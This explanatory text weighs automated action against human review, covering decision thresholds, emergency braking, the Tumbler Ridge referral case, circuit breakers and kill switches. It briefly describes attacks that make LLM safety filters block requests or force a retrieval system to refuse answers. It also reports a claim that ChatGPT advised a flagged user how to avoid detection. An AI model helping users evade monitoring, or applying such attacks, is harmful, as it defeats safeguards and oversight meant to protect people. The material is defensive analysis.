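A human check before each action would have caught many of the errors described so far, but some harm happens before anyone can finish checking. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h when a stationary lorry appears 20 metres ahead. The car covers that distance in 1.4 seconds, so a driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react hits the lorry before braking. Software that brakes immediately would stop the car in about 12 metres.

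The argument for tight coupling is strongest in cases like this, where all of its five premises hold:

1. The harm grows while one waits.
2. No human can decide in time.
3. The classifier is right often enough for this particular action.
4. The action stops the harm.
5. No adversary controls the trigger.

If all five premises are true, adding a human check makes the system worse, because it prevents some needless braking but causes crashes. The first two premises alone, which are about time, don't establish this conclusion, because a fast attack doesn't justify a fast action that is usually wrong or doesn't work.

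### How sure is sure enough

Whether a classifier is right often enough depends on the action. Let *p* be the probability that a flag is right, *B* the loss that the company avoids by acting now instead of waiting, and *C* the cost of acting against a harmless case. Acting at once gains *B* with probability *p* and costs *C* with probability 1 − *p*:

expected gain = *p* × *B* − (1 − *p*) × *C*

This is positive when

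*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

If *B* is 20 and *C* is 1, the bar is 1/21, or about 5%, so acting immediately is worthwhile even if most flags are wrong. If the two values are reversed, the bar rises to about 95%.

It is easy to put the wrong numbers into this rule. The probability *p* is the share of flags with a given score that turn out to be right at the company's real base rate, not the classifier's score itself. *B* is only the part of the harm that immediate action prevents and later action would not. Even for a dreadful picture, *B* may be small if a moderator would see it within a minute anyway.

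On the upload platform from the earlier examples, only 0.9% of flags were correct. Removing every flagged picture immediately makes sense there only if leaving a harmful picture up until someone reviews it does more than 105 times as much harm as wrongly removing a harmless one. That might be true of some kinds of material, but it is very unlikely to be true of beach photographs.

The same threshold won't suit every action, because *B* and *C* differ between actions even when the flag is the same. Suppose a bank's classifier flags a transfer of €2,000 as possible fraud. The figures below are invented, and each *B* includes only the further loss that the step prevents.

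| Immediate action | *B* | *C* | Bar for *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the transfer for an hour | €1,800 | €10 | 0.6% |
| Block the card for a day | €500 | €100 | 17% |
| Close the account | €100 | €3,000 | 97% |

If flags like this are right 30% of the time, the bank should hold the transfer and block the card, but investigate before closing the account. If it used one threshold for all three actions, it would close accounts of customers who are almost certainly honest at 0.6%, or let nearly all the stolen money go at 97%.

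The rule treats each flag separately, which is a mistake when errors share a cause. Suppose *B* is 20, *C* is 1, and the classifier raises 100 flags a day, of which 10 are right. Its precision is 10%, twice the bar, and acting at once gains 200 − 90 = 110 a day. If a shared fault then flags 10,000 harmless cases in one day, the company loses 9,800, which cancels the gains of 89 ordinary days.

If a day with such a burst of errors comes more than about once in 90 days, acting immediately does more harm than good. A month-long trial would probably not include such a day, so it would still measure a precision of 10%. Even a correct long-run average understates the harm if a burst of errors does more damage than the same errors spread out.

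### Emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking provides unusually good evidence for letting a system act without waiting for a person. Cicchino (2017), of the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, compared police-reported crashes in 22 US states. Cars that only warned the driver hit the vehicle ahead 27% less often than the same models without the equipment. For cars that also braked, the reduction was 50%. Crashes with injuries fell by 20% with a warning alone and by 56% with both.

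The gap between warning and braking roughly measures what a car gains by not waiting for its driver. The measure is imprecise because this was not an experiment, and people who pay extra for safety equipment may drive differently. But the benefit has lasted as the equipment has spread. PARTS (2025), a partnership between carmakers and the US government, estimated that automatic braking prevented 46% of such crashes in models from 2015 to 2017 and 52% in models from 2021 to 2023.

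Cicchino also found that cars that braked automatically were 20% more likely to be hit from behind. If both figures are accurate, 100 crashes in which a car hits the one ahead would become 50, and 100 in which it is hit from behind would become 120, a net reduction of 15%. Some of the additional crashes may have followed correct braking, since a sudden stop gives the driver behind less time to react. The net benefit should grow as more of the cars behind also brake automatically.

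False braking is harder to measure. In February 2022, the US road safety regulator NHTSA opened an investigation into 1.7 million Hondas after 278 complaints of braking for no apparent reason. Six complainants alleged a collision with minor injuries. That is about one complaint per 6,100 cars, but many drivers never complain, and the rate doesn't measure how often the cars braked correctly. NHTSA later extended the investigation to about 3 million cars.

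Even emergency braking involves some waiting. Engineers usually make the car brake only when the driver has little chance left of avoiding the crash, because many apparent collisions are avoided when someone steers away. Waiting until then does almost no harm, and it raises *p*. A system that acts without a person therefore doesn't have to act on the first flag.

### Attacks that outrun the analyst

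Some computer attacks also spread too fast for people to decide how to respond. In *Inside the Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) found that the worm, a self-copying program, doubled its number of infected machines every 8.5 seconds in its first minute and infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes.

Human intruders are slower but can still move faster than an analyst can respond. CrowdStrike (2025), a security vendor, measured how long criminals took to move from the first computer they broke into to another one. The average for 2024 was 48 minutes, and the fastest took 51 seconds. CrowdStrike sells automated protection and saw only the intrusions its own staff or products detected, so these figures may not be typical. An analyst who needs half an hour would be in time to stop an intruder who takes 48 minutes, but the average doesn't show how many intruders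 take less than half an hour.

Automatic containment cuts a suspicious computer off from the network or disables an account that an attacker seems to control. Microsoft said in October 2023 that its version had saved more than 6,500 devices from being encrypted by ransomware since August. This is a vendor's estimate of how many devices would otherwise have been encrypted, and some of the attackers were testers hired by the customers. It also doesn't count the harmless accounts the software disabled, so it shows that the action can stop the harm but not that *p* was above the bar.

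In the previous section's example, the company's classifier forwards 1,000 alerts a day, of which about 9.5 are real. If letting an attack continue until an analyst is free does 500 times as much harm as wrongly cutting off one computer, then cutting a computer off is justified when the chance of a real attack is above about 0.2%. The forwarded alerts average 0.95%, so the company would act on all of them and cut off about 990 harmless computers a day. In a company of 2,000 people, nobody could work properly, and each additional error would do far more harm than the first. The company could avoid this by cutting off only the 20 or 30 most suspicious computers.

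The harm from isolating a machine, *C*, also depends on what the machine is used for. An employee who loses a laptop for an hour can do other work, but a hospital that loses access to the server holding its medication records may have to delay treatment. The same flag can therefore justify isolating the laptop at once but calling an analyst about the server. A quick way to undo the isolation lowers *C* in both cases.

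### Tumbler Ridge

Companies can also do too little about a flag. On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at the local secondary school, and then killed herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 but had not told the police.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described in a letter to Canadian ministers how the company handled the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account. An automated system detected the account, and staff then reviewed it to decide whether the user had broken the rules and whether to inform the police. They banned the account but did not identify "credible and imminent planning". CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026) quotes the company's threshold for informing the police as "an imminent and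 credible risk of serious physical harm to others".

The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, says that Van Rootselaar had described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. About a dozen OpenAI employees discussed the chats, and some urged managers to contact the police.

The victims' families, survivors, the provincial government and the school district have since sued OpenAI. According to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas* (2026), the plaintiffs say that two employees who reviewed the account considered the threat credible and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, reports a further claim that the company's global affairs team overruled such recommendations. OpenAI denies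 this, and no court has ruled on it.

OpenAI flagged the account about eight months before the attack, so people had ample time to consider it. The case therefore lends little support to the premise that no human can decide in time. It is better evidence that two actions based on the same flag can need different thresholds, since a ban takes away the owner's access to a chatbot, while a report to the police may bring armed officers to the owner's home.

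The ban did not stop Van Rootselaar from using ChatGPT. O'Leary admits that OpenAI's system for detecting returning users missed her second account, which the company discovered only after her name became public. Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret* quotes Mother Jones as reporting that, when she used that account, ChatGPT advised her how to avoid being flagged again. If so, the ban may have moved her from an account OpenAI was watching to one where its classifiers had less to detect.

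OpenAI had reasons to be cautious about involving the police, telling CityNews that unannounced visits can be distressing and that referrals raise privacy concerns. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) notes that people also discuss violence in fiction, history and politics, so many conversations about violence are harmless. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, also based on the Wall Street Journal's reporting, says the company typically referred about 15 to 30 cases a year, while its investigators wanted to refer far more.

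The decision rule makes the disagreement clearer. Here, *B* is the harm a referral would be expected to prevent if the user really was planning an attack. Suppose a mass shooting is 10,000 times as harmful as a needless police visit (*C*), and a visit prevents one planned shooting in ten. *B* is then 1,000 times *C*, and the threshold for a referral is about a 0.1% chance that the user is planning an attack. If a visit prevents only one in a hundred, the threshold is about 1%.

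Both bars are far below what would normally count as credible and imminent. But at 0.1%, the police would visit about 1,000 people for each one who was planning an attack. They might then investigate each report less carefully, which would reduce *B* and raise the bar again. The rule supports a much lower bar than OpenAI seems to have used, but calculating the right one would require unpublished figures.

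No one can know whether a referral would have prevented this attack. Financial Express' *The chatbot killer* reports that police had visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed firearms. Officers who knew the household might have taken a report from OpenAI especially seriously, or they might have concluded that they had no grounds to do more than before.

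According to Infobae, OpenAI argues in court that it had no duty to warn the police and that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. The province and the school district cite more than 29,000 messages. The larger count may include ChatGPT's replies, but neither figure shows how dangerous the account looked in June. Mother Jones reported that the first account had discussed attacking a well-known shopping mall, which could have been a warning even though the target was different.

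O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account under its current criteria, which no longer require a user to discuss the target, means and timing. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said he was "deeply sorry" that it hadn't alerted the police, according to DW. Neither statement shows what a careful reviewer should have concluded in June 2025, because everyone who judges the decision now knows how it ended.

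Other cases ended differently. Mint describes a teenager in Texas who used ChatGPT to act out a shooting at his school and uploaded a picture of himself with a gun. OpenAI didn't report him, and the employees knew of no violence by him since. *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026) describes a Florida man who told ChatGPT he would kill his former girlfriend. OpenAI informed the FBI, and he later pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation.

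Human review can also reverse an automatic action that was right. IBTimes UK's *Woman Says ChatGPT Helped Her 'Mentally Unstable' Stalker Find Her* describes a lawsuit claiming that OpenAI's software flagged a man's account over "mass casualty weapons". The company suspended his access, then restored it after a person reviewed the case. Police later arrested him over bomb threats and an assault. These claims, too, are unproven.

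OpenAI now refers many more cases. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) reports the company's figure, which is more than 25 times the old rate if the earlier range of 15 to 30 a year is correct. OpenAI says the referrals help disrupt violent plots, but Rijo notes that it hasn't said how many led to arrests or charges. One of the two news reports OpenAI cites is about a Brazilian farmer who spent 54 days in custody and whose lawyer denies his guilt. Without outcomes for all the referrals, nobody outside the company can estimate *p*. The flagged users OpenAI does not refer are another example of selective labels.

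More evidence may appear. CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 a US judge ordered the release of the chat logs with limited redactions. The logs can show what Van Rootselaar wrote, but probably not how the reviewers reasoned or how many similar accounts they had seen. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI is also contesting an order from the province's privacy commissioner to hand over documents.

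### Responses that attackers provoke

An adversary can deliberately trigger many automatic responses and use them to cause harm. Automatic braking is different because the driver of the lorry ahead isn't trying to make the car brake.

Suppose a platform suspends an account as soon as ten users report it. On a normal day it suspends 200 accounts, 180 of them correctly, a precision of 90%. Then a group with many accounts files false reports that get another 800 harmless people suspended in one day. Precision falls to 18%, although neither the rule nor the honest users have changed. *C* rises as well, because attackers choose victims and moments that make a suspension especially harmful. Precision measured before the attack therefore can't be used to estimate precision or *C* during it.

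Account lockouts are an old example. Many services lock an account after several wrong passwords to stop people from guessing, so anyone who knows the user name can lock the owner out. Pinkas and Sander (2002), in *Securing Passwords Against Dictionary Attacks*, mention bidders in online auctions who did this to their rivals. If five wrong passwords lock an account for 15 minutes, an attacker can keep 1,000 employees from logging in with fewer than six attempts a second.

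In its digital identity guidelines, the US standards institute NIST recommends several ways to slow down the guesser without shutting out the owner. A service can increase the wait before each further attempt, require a puzzle that is hard for software to solve, or treat attempts from the owner's usual network address more leniently.

Coordinated false reports work in a similar way. Meta said in 2022 that it had removed about 2,800 accounts, groups and pages in Indonesia that had worked together to report people falsely for offences such as hate speech and terrorism. That figure does not show how many victims lost their accounts. A platform can weaken such campaigns by giving less weight to reports from users whose past reports were wrong. It can also treat a burst of reports only as a reason to look at the content, since a hundred reports from one coordinated group contain little more information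 than one.

Forged takedown notices exploit the law as well as software. To keep its protection against copyright claims, a US platform has to remove material promptly after a valid notice. If the uploader objects, the platform normally waits at least ten business days before restoring it. A forger can therefore keep a competitor's material offline for two weeks even if the competitor objects immediately.

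In a 2023 lawsuit, Google accused two men of using at least 65 accounts to send fraudulent takedown notices against more than 117,000 web addresses. A year earlier, the games company Bungie sued a YouTuber, alleging that he had sent 96 notices in the name of Bungie's copyright agent. In these cases, a notice triggers the action instead of a classifier's flag, and the weakness is that senders can lie about who they are. Checking the sender's identity before acting would have stopped the Bungie forgeries, but a better classifier for copied videos would not have, because the videos did contain Bungie's material.

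Language model filters, which block requests that look dangerous, have made the same attack possible with a few words of text. In *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024) searched for harmless-looking text that would make a filter block any request it was added to. Strings of about 30 characters made Meta's Llama Guard 3 filter block more than 97% of users' requests.

The attacker first has to get the text into other people's requests, for example by altering a template that many users share. The strongest results also required access to the filter's internal workings, which is available for published models but not for most commercial ones. The 97% figure measures what happens after a successful intrusion, not how easy the intrusion is, and it applies to one filter from 2024.

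An attacker may be able to block an answer without changing the request. In *Machine Against the RAG*, Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2025) added a single document to the collection that a system searches before answering questions. They wrote it so that the system would retrieve it for a particular question and then refuse to answer. The method didn't require access to the model's internals, but it targets chosen questions and does not shut down the whole service.

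If a filter checks the user's words, the template and each retrieved document separately, the system can discard the part that triggered the filter and still answer the request. The operator should also not count a flag on the template or a retrieved document against the user's account, since the user may never have seen that text.

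## Circuit breakers

Even where acting at once is worth its errors, a company can limit how many errors it makes before anyone notices. A circuit breaker does this by automatically halting or limiting a stream of actions when a measured quantity passes a limit. In a house, the quantity is electric current. On the upload platform, it might be the number of pictures removed in an hour. The breaker doesn't judge single cases, so it can contain a shared fault before anyone knows what the fault is. (A method of training language models that Zou and colleagues published in 2024 has the same name but is unrelated, since it changes the model itself and does not monitor a stream of actions.)

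### The software pattern

Engineers mostly use breakers between programs. Suppose an online shop sends each purchase to a payment service for approval, and the payment service stops responding. Each request then waits until it times out, and the waiting requests use up memory and connections until the shop fails too. Michael Nygard's book *Release It!* (2007) popularised the circuit breaker as a remedy, and Fowler's *Circuit Breaker* (2014) explains it with working code.

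The shop sends its requests through a small program, called a circuit breaker, that counts failures. The breaker starts closed, which means that requests pass through it, as current passes through a closed breaker in a house. When the count reaches a limit (five in Fowler's example), the breaker opens. It then rejects every request immediately, so the shop doesn't have to wait and the payment service has less load. After a pause, the breaker becomes half-open and lets one request through as a trial. If the trial succeeds, the breaker closes again. If it fails, the pause starts over.

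In the simplest version, any success resets the failure count. This works when the payment service is completely down, but not when it fails part of the time. If one request in ten fails at random, it takes about 111,000 requests on average before five fail in a row. Fowler therefore suggests that a more sophisticated breaker could trip at a certain failure rate, such as 50%, or have different limits for different errors. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker Pattern* instead counts the failures within a set period. Some errors shouldn't count at all, such as when a payment service declines an expired card, because the service is working properly.

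The shop also needs a plan for the requests that an open breaker blocks. It could queue card payments for later, or show customers slightly old data. Fowler adds that staff should be able to trip and reset a breaker by hand.

### What to count

A breaker that counts technical errors would not protect the upload platform from a faulty classifier. When the classifier wrongly removes the beach photograph, no request times out and no program reports an error. Paul and Nandy found that most failures in AI components return a success code, and concluded that a breaker has to measure output quality. The classifier's confidence is a poor measure of quality, because a bad update can make the classifier both less accurate and more confident about harmless pictures.

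The platform can instead count removals, appeals or reversals. It knows the number of removals at once, but a sudden rise could mean either a fault or a wave of real pornography. Reversals are much better evidence of error, but they come late, and only for owners who object. Appeals come sooner but include complaints from people who did break the rules.

A rise in the share of wrong removals reveals a fault only if most removals are normally right. Suppose a classifier makes 420 removals an hour, 90% of them correct, and a fault adds 3,750 wrong ones. The share of wrong removals jumps from 10% to 91%. On the example platform, where only 0.9% of flags are right, the same fault raises the share from 99.1% to 99.9%, a change too small to notice. The company has to watch the number of removals or reversals there instead.

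### A breaker on the upload platform

The platform's classifier normally flags about 420 uploads an hour, and software removes them all. If a bad update raises the false positive rate from 0.1% to 1%, the classifier flags about 4,170 uploads an hour. If nobody notices for eight hours, the platform removes more than 33,000 pictures, nearly all of them harmless.

A breaker set at three times the normal hourly count stops removals at 1,260, about 18 minutes after the fault begins. This prevents 96% of the removals that would otherwise occur.

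How soon the breaker trips depends on how it counts removals. If the count resets every hour on the hour and the fault begins 13 minutes before a reset, the breaker trips only after 31 minutes and about 2,160 removals. A count that always covers the latest 60 minutes trips the breaker after 13 minutes, because it still includes normal removals from before the fault.

A shorter counting period makes the breaker faster:

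| Counting period | Normal count | Limit | Time to trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 420 | 1,260 | 18 minutes |
| Five minutes | 35 | 105 | 90 seconds |
| One minute | 7 | 21 | 18 seconds |

However, small counts vary more, so even if flags arrive independently, the one-minute breaker would trip by chance about once every seven weeks, while the five-minute breaker would almost never trip by chance. Real flags also come in bunches. If a wedding guest uploads 150 pictures of a pool party and the classifier misjudges most of them, that guest alone could trip the five-minute breaker. The company can prevent this by limiting how much one account adds to the count.

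### Faults that stay below the limit

If the update instead raises the false positive rate to only 0.25%, the classifier flags about 1,050 uploads an hour and the hourly breaker never trips. Within two hours, this smaller fault has caused more additional wrong removals than the larger one did before the breaker stopped it, and after a month it has caused 450,000.

A breaker can catch such a fault by adding up small excesses over time. Wu, Nagori and colleagues (2026), in *ClinGuard*, use this method, known as a cumulative sum, in their design for supervising AI assistants in hospitals. On the upload platform, the company could update a running total *S* every hour:

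new *S* = the larger of 0 and (old *S* + removals this hour − 500)

The 500 is the normal 420 removals an hour plus an allowance of 80 for ordinary variation. In normal hours, *S* stays at or near zero. At 1,050 removals an hour, it grows by about 550 every hour, so a breaker with a limit of 1,500 trips in the third hour.

This circuit breaker would also have missed Discord's fault. About 120 wrong bans a day would add about 1% to the example platform's 10,000 daily removals, which is probably less than the difference between a rainy weekend and a sunny one.

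A fault can also be severe but confined to a small group. Suppose members of a breastfeeding support group upload 500 pictures an hour, and after an update the classifier flags every one. The platform's total rises to about 920 an hour, which isn't enough to trip the breaker, so the group loses every picture it uploads.

A separate breaker for the group would solve this, but it would need a different rule. The group normally loses one picture every two hours, so a limit of three times the normal count would trip the breaker about twice a day by chance. A limit of 10 an hour would almost never trip it by chance and would stop the fault after 72 seconds. The company would still have to think of the group before the fault occurs. Wu and colleagues' breaker checks for differences between groups of patients, which also requires someone to define the groups.

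### Trading halts

Much of the practical experience with breakers comes from financial markets. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones share index fell about 9% in 13 minutes and rebounded within minutes. Much of the selling was in the E-Mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010, quoted in Mother Jones, 2010), a report by the staffs of two US market regulators, the CFTC and SEC, describes what happened. One firm's algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts, worth $1.9 billion, and other investors were selling too. At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, more buyers appeared, and prices stabilised when trading resumed.

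According to IFM (2011), traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but the exchange executed none. This gave new buyers time to arrive before the next sale pushed the price down further. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the original seller's algorithm kept selling into a rising market until 2:51. The pause seems to have worked by weakening the link between one sale and the next.

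The evidence is strong for a single event, because the pause came exactly at the contract's lowest price of the day. FIA, a futures industry association, also reports that the gap between buying and selling prices quickly returned to normal. But nobody can know whether buyers would have come back a few seconds later without the pause.

The pause also covered only one part of the market. According to FOW, a second shortage of buyers began in individual shares at 2:45 p.m. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), written by US exchanges with advice from trading firms, notes that some securities fell to one cent. The market-wide circuit breaker could not help, because its first limit was a 10% fall and no longer applied after 2:30 p.m. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that a joint advisory committee concluded the five-second pause had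 worked well but might be too short after major news.

On 4 January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker that paused stock trading for 15 minutes if a leading share index fell 5%, and ended trading for the day if it fell 7%. The index reached both limits that day and again on 7 January, when trading ended within half an hour of the opening. The regulator suspended the breaker that evening.

One explanation is the "magnet effect". Traders who expect a halt may hurry to sell before it, which pushes the price towards the limit. The Working Group quotes a 2016 advisory subcommittee that saw some evidence of this in China. Something similar may have happened in the US on 27 October 1997, when a fall of about 4.5% paused trading for half an hour. After the market reopened, it reached the second limit in only 24 minutes. In both countries the second limit was close to the first and closed the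 market for the day, so traders had good reason to hurry.

By 2020, US trading halted for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 fell 7% or 13%, and closed for the day if it fell 20%. The index reached the 7% limit on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. The Working Group found no magnet effect at 7% or 13%, and drew no conclusion about the 20% limit. On 11 March the index fell as much as 6.07% but did not reach 7%. On the four days with halts, it fell further after trading resumed but never reached 13%.

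The World Federation of Exchanges, an industry association, found that traders tended to avoid aggressive trading just before the halts. Exchanges run the halts, so neither of these studies is independent. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy, by contrast, observed that prices seemed to fall faster as they approached the limit. That doesn't prove a magnet effect either, since only unusually steep falls reach the limit. MIT Sloan describes a model by Chen and co-authors that avoids this problem by comparing the same market with and without a breaker. In the model, a breaker generally lowered prices.

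It is harder to tell whether the halts of March 2020 helped. The Working Group reports that prices fluctuated less after trading resumed, but we can't know how they would have moved on those days without a halt. The index closed more than 7% down on three of the four days, which doesn't mean the breaker failed, because the bad news was real and a halt can only give people time to consider it.

Linked markets also stopped late. CME halted its futures trading by hand, on a conference call, about a minute after each halt began, and traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts in the meantime. An upload platform would have a similar gap if its breaker stopped removals but software kept adding strikes and closing accounts because of earlier removals.

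A market can recover during a trading halt because new buyers arrive. But if a circuit breaker pauses a faulty classifier for 15 minutes, the classifier will be just as faulty afterward unless someone repairs it.

### An experiment with planted faults

Paul and Nandy's experiment is closer to a classifier's workflow. They planted faults by, for example, swapping the model that indexed the system's documents or slowing the system down in steps of 200 milliseconds. After five failures in 30 seconds, the breaker opened for 30 seconds, and the later components received a prepared fallback reply instead of waiting. The breakers cut the average number of components that a fault reached by 89%, from 3.8 to 0.4.

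A fault reaches a whole number of components, so an average of 0.4 means it reached none in at least 60% of runs. But this measure doesn't count the people affected, and a user who receives a fallback reply still doesn't get an answer.

The 89% also depends on the breaker detecting the fault. The researchers planted faults from their own list, but a real fault may be a kind nobody has thought to measure. Even in the test, separate checks on output quality caught only 73% of the faults that produced plausible but wrong output. Paul and Nandy also found that no single safeguard dealt with more than 40% of failure types. The test is good evidence that breakers can contain the faults they detect, but the 89% figure probably won't carry over to other systems.

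The same trip condition won't work on the upload platform either. The platform removes an average of 3.5 harmless pictures every 30 seconds, so a breaker set at five wrong removals in 30 seconds would trip within a few minutes on an ordinary day.

### What an open breaker leaves in place

When the platform's breaker trips, it stops the correct removals along with the wrong ones. If flagged uploads then appear on the platform, they include about four harmful ones every hour that would otherwise have been removed.

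The platform could instead hold flagged uploads back until the fault is gone. This keeps the four harmful pictures out but delays more than 4,000 harmless ones an hour. The platform could also send all flagged uploads to moderators, but it would need 35 moderators, each checking 120 pictures an hour. If the fault came with an update, it is probably best to go back to the previous version of the classifier, which is similar to Cloudflare's "fail stale" rule.

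When a classifier is faulty, the platform should suspend account closures first, because a wrong closure does a lot of harm and a justified one can usually wait an hour. It can keep removing exact copies of known illegal pictures, since this doesn't depend on the classifier.

In ClinGuard, the circuit breaker reduces the AI assistant's independence instead of switching it off. There are three levels of independence. At the highest, the assistant carries out certain low-risk administrative tasks alone. At the middle level it needs a person's approval, and at the lowest it only writes drafts. If near-misses or delays increase, for example, the breaker lowers the level and sends the remaining tasks to people. This works only if those people have time for the extra work.

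Wu and colleagues have tested the design on a workstation, not in patient care. One of its breakers acted in less than half a millisecond. But none of the assistant's proposals were approved in these tests, partly because the patient records lacked required documents, so the results can't show how often the breaker would interrupt good work.

The platform also has to decide when to close the breaker again. A single trial, as in Fowler's code, would give almost no evidence that the classifier has been repaired, because even the faulty one handles 99% of harmless pictures correctly. A better test would have the classifier score new uploads without the platform acting on the scores. Among 10,000 uploads, which arrive in under 90 seconds, a repaired classifier would flag about 10 and a faulty one about 100.

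A timer alone is not enough. If the breaker closed automatically after 30 minutes while the fault continued, the platform would remove 1,260 pictures every 48 minutes, or 1,575 an hour, which is almost four times the normal rate.

### Tiers and disconnection

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a circuit breaker with several tiers for a future market in which AI agents trade services with one another. A sudden rise in transactions, for instance, could trip it. The lowest tier would raise the cost of transactions for certain agents or limit how many they can make. The highest would pause all non-essential activity until someone had classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it.

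The decision rule in the previous section supports using tiers, because a step that does little harm when triggered by mistake can have a low limit. On the upload platform, a first tier could stop new strikes and account closures at 840 removals an hour, twice the normal rate. In the example, it would trip after 12 minutes. A false alarm would only delay some penalties, so the company could set this limit even lower. Stopping the removals themselves would do more harm, so that tier needs a higher limit. But each tier adds a limit that someone can set wrongly.

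Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, says that if the breaker itself fails, the system should disconnect by default instead of continuing to run. This is compatible with tiers, which determine how far a working breaker goes. He also thinks automatic breakers are generally unsuitable for the most drastic shutdowns, such as cutting off power, because a false alarm would do too much harm.

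Disconnecting an AI system is a sensible default when its actions might do damage. Disconnecting a classifier that protects people could mean failing open or failing closed, so a company has to choose a default for each action. For example, if the program that counts removals breaks, the platform could stop closing accounts but keep holding back flagged pictures.

### Breakers that attackers trip

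To get harmful pictures past the classifier, an attacker can try to trip the breaker first. On the upload platform, this takes about 840 additional removals in an hour, so fewer than 900 pornographic pictures from fake accounts would be enough. The classifier would correctly remove nearly all of them, but the breaker counts correct removals as well as mistaken ones. If the open breaker lets everything through, the attacker can then upload anything.

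A genuine emergency can also trip a circuit breaker. After the mosque shootings in Christchurch in 2019, Facebook said it had removed 1.5 million copies of the attacker's video within 24 hours. A breaker that reacted only to the number of removals could have switched off automatic removal when it was most needed.

Tomašev and colleagues want to keep the details of monitoring secret from the agents so that the agents can't exploit them. On an upload platform, secrecy would only delay an attacker, who can find the limit by uploading pictures until the removals stop. Separate breakers for new and established accounts would help more, because the attacker's fake accounts would then trip only the breaker for new ones. Holding flagged uploads while the breaker is open also removes most of the attacker's gain, though the attacker can still cause delays for other users.

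Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers mainly for accidents, because an adversary adapts to them. Against an adversary, he prefers measures that people impose deliberately and keep in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. A breaker that resets on a timer is particularly weak against an attacker, who can wait for the reset.

When a breaker trips, staff need to find out quickly whether the cause is a faulty classifier, an attack or a real emergency. A moderator can check 20 of the latest removals in ten minutes. If the classifier is faulty, probably none of the 20 will be correct. If the cause is an attack or a real emergency, about 13 will be correct, and staff can turn the removals back on with a higher limit.

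## Kill switches

A kill switch is a prepared way to turn off a whole function at once, normally by human decision. On the upload platform, it could stop picture removals or account closures. A kill switch can help when a circuit breaker doesn't trip, since a breaker reacts only to the quantity it measures. Discord's bug caused about 120 wrong bans a day, too few to trip most breakers, so an employee who noticed it would have needed another way to stop the bans. Preparation matters because staff who improvise may take too long or may stop other things that people depend on.

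### Stopping, rolling back and pausing

A rollback restores an earlier version of the software, so the function keeps running, but staff first have to know which change caused the fault and whether the earlier version still works. A pause only delays actions. If the platform pauses account closures for an hour, the same accounts close an hour later unless someone intervenes. A kill switch stops the function until someone decides to restart it.

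| | Who or what starts it | What staff must know first | Effect on picture removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breaker | Software, at a set limit | Nothing | They stop or slow down |
| Rollback | Usually a person | Which change caused the fault | They continue with the earlier classifier |
| Pause | A person or software | Roughly how long the trouble will last | They happen later |
| Kill switch | A person | That something is badly wrong | They stop until someone restarts them |

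The great advantage of a kill switch is that staff can use it before they understand the fault.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

On 1 August 2012, software at Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, sent millions of unwanted orders to the stock market in about 45 minutes. Knight lost more than $460 million. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the US Securities and Exchange Commission's case against Knight. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

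The software was a router that followed written rules, not AI. It divided customers' orders into smaller ones and sent these to exchanges. Knight had added code for a new trading programme that started that day, and a marker on an order activated this code. The marker came from Power Peg, an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked, so the marker still started Power Peg on that server.

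Power Peg originally stopped trading when a customer's order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the code that counted the shares, so the function no longer stopped at that point. Knight did not retest Power Peg after the change. The router made more than 4 million trades from 212 customer orders, or about 19,000 per order.

Knight had several chances to notice the problem. From 8:01 a.m., one of its systems sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened at 9:30, senior employees saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop orders. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion in shares it did not want and had sold another $3.15 billion in shares it did not own. Together, these positions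 grew by an average of $2.5 million a second, so a working limit would have stopped the orders almost immediately.

The SEC found that Knight had no procedure for halting the router. Knight's technology team looked for the cause while the router kept trading. During the search, the team rolled back the seven servers where the new code worked correctly to the faulty version, and the marker then started Power Peg on those servers too. With a kill switch, the team could have stopped the router as soon as they saw it was malfunctioning, before finding the cause.

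The loss averaged about $10 million a minute. At a steady rate, stopping after five minutes would have limited it to about $51 million. The loss probably grew faster after the failed repair, so an early stop would probably have saved even more.

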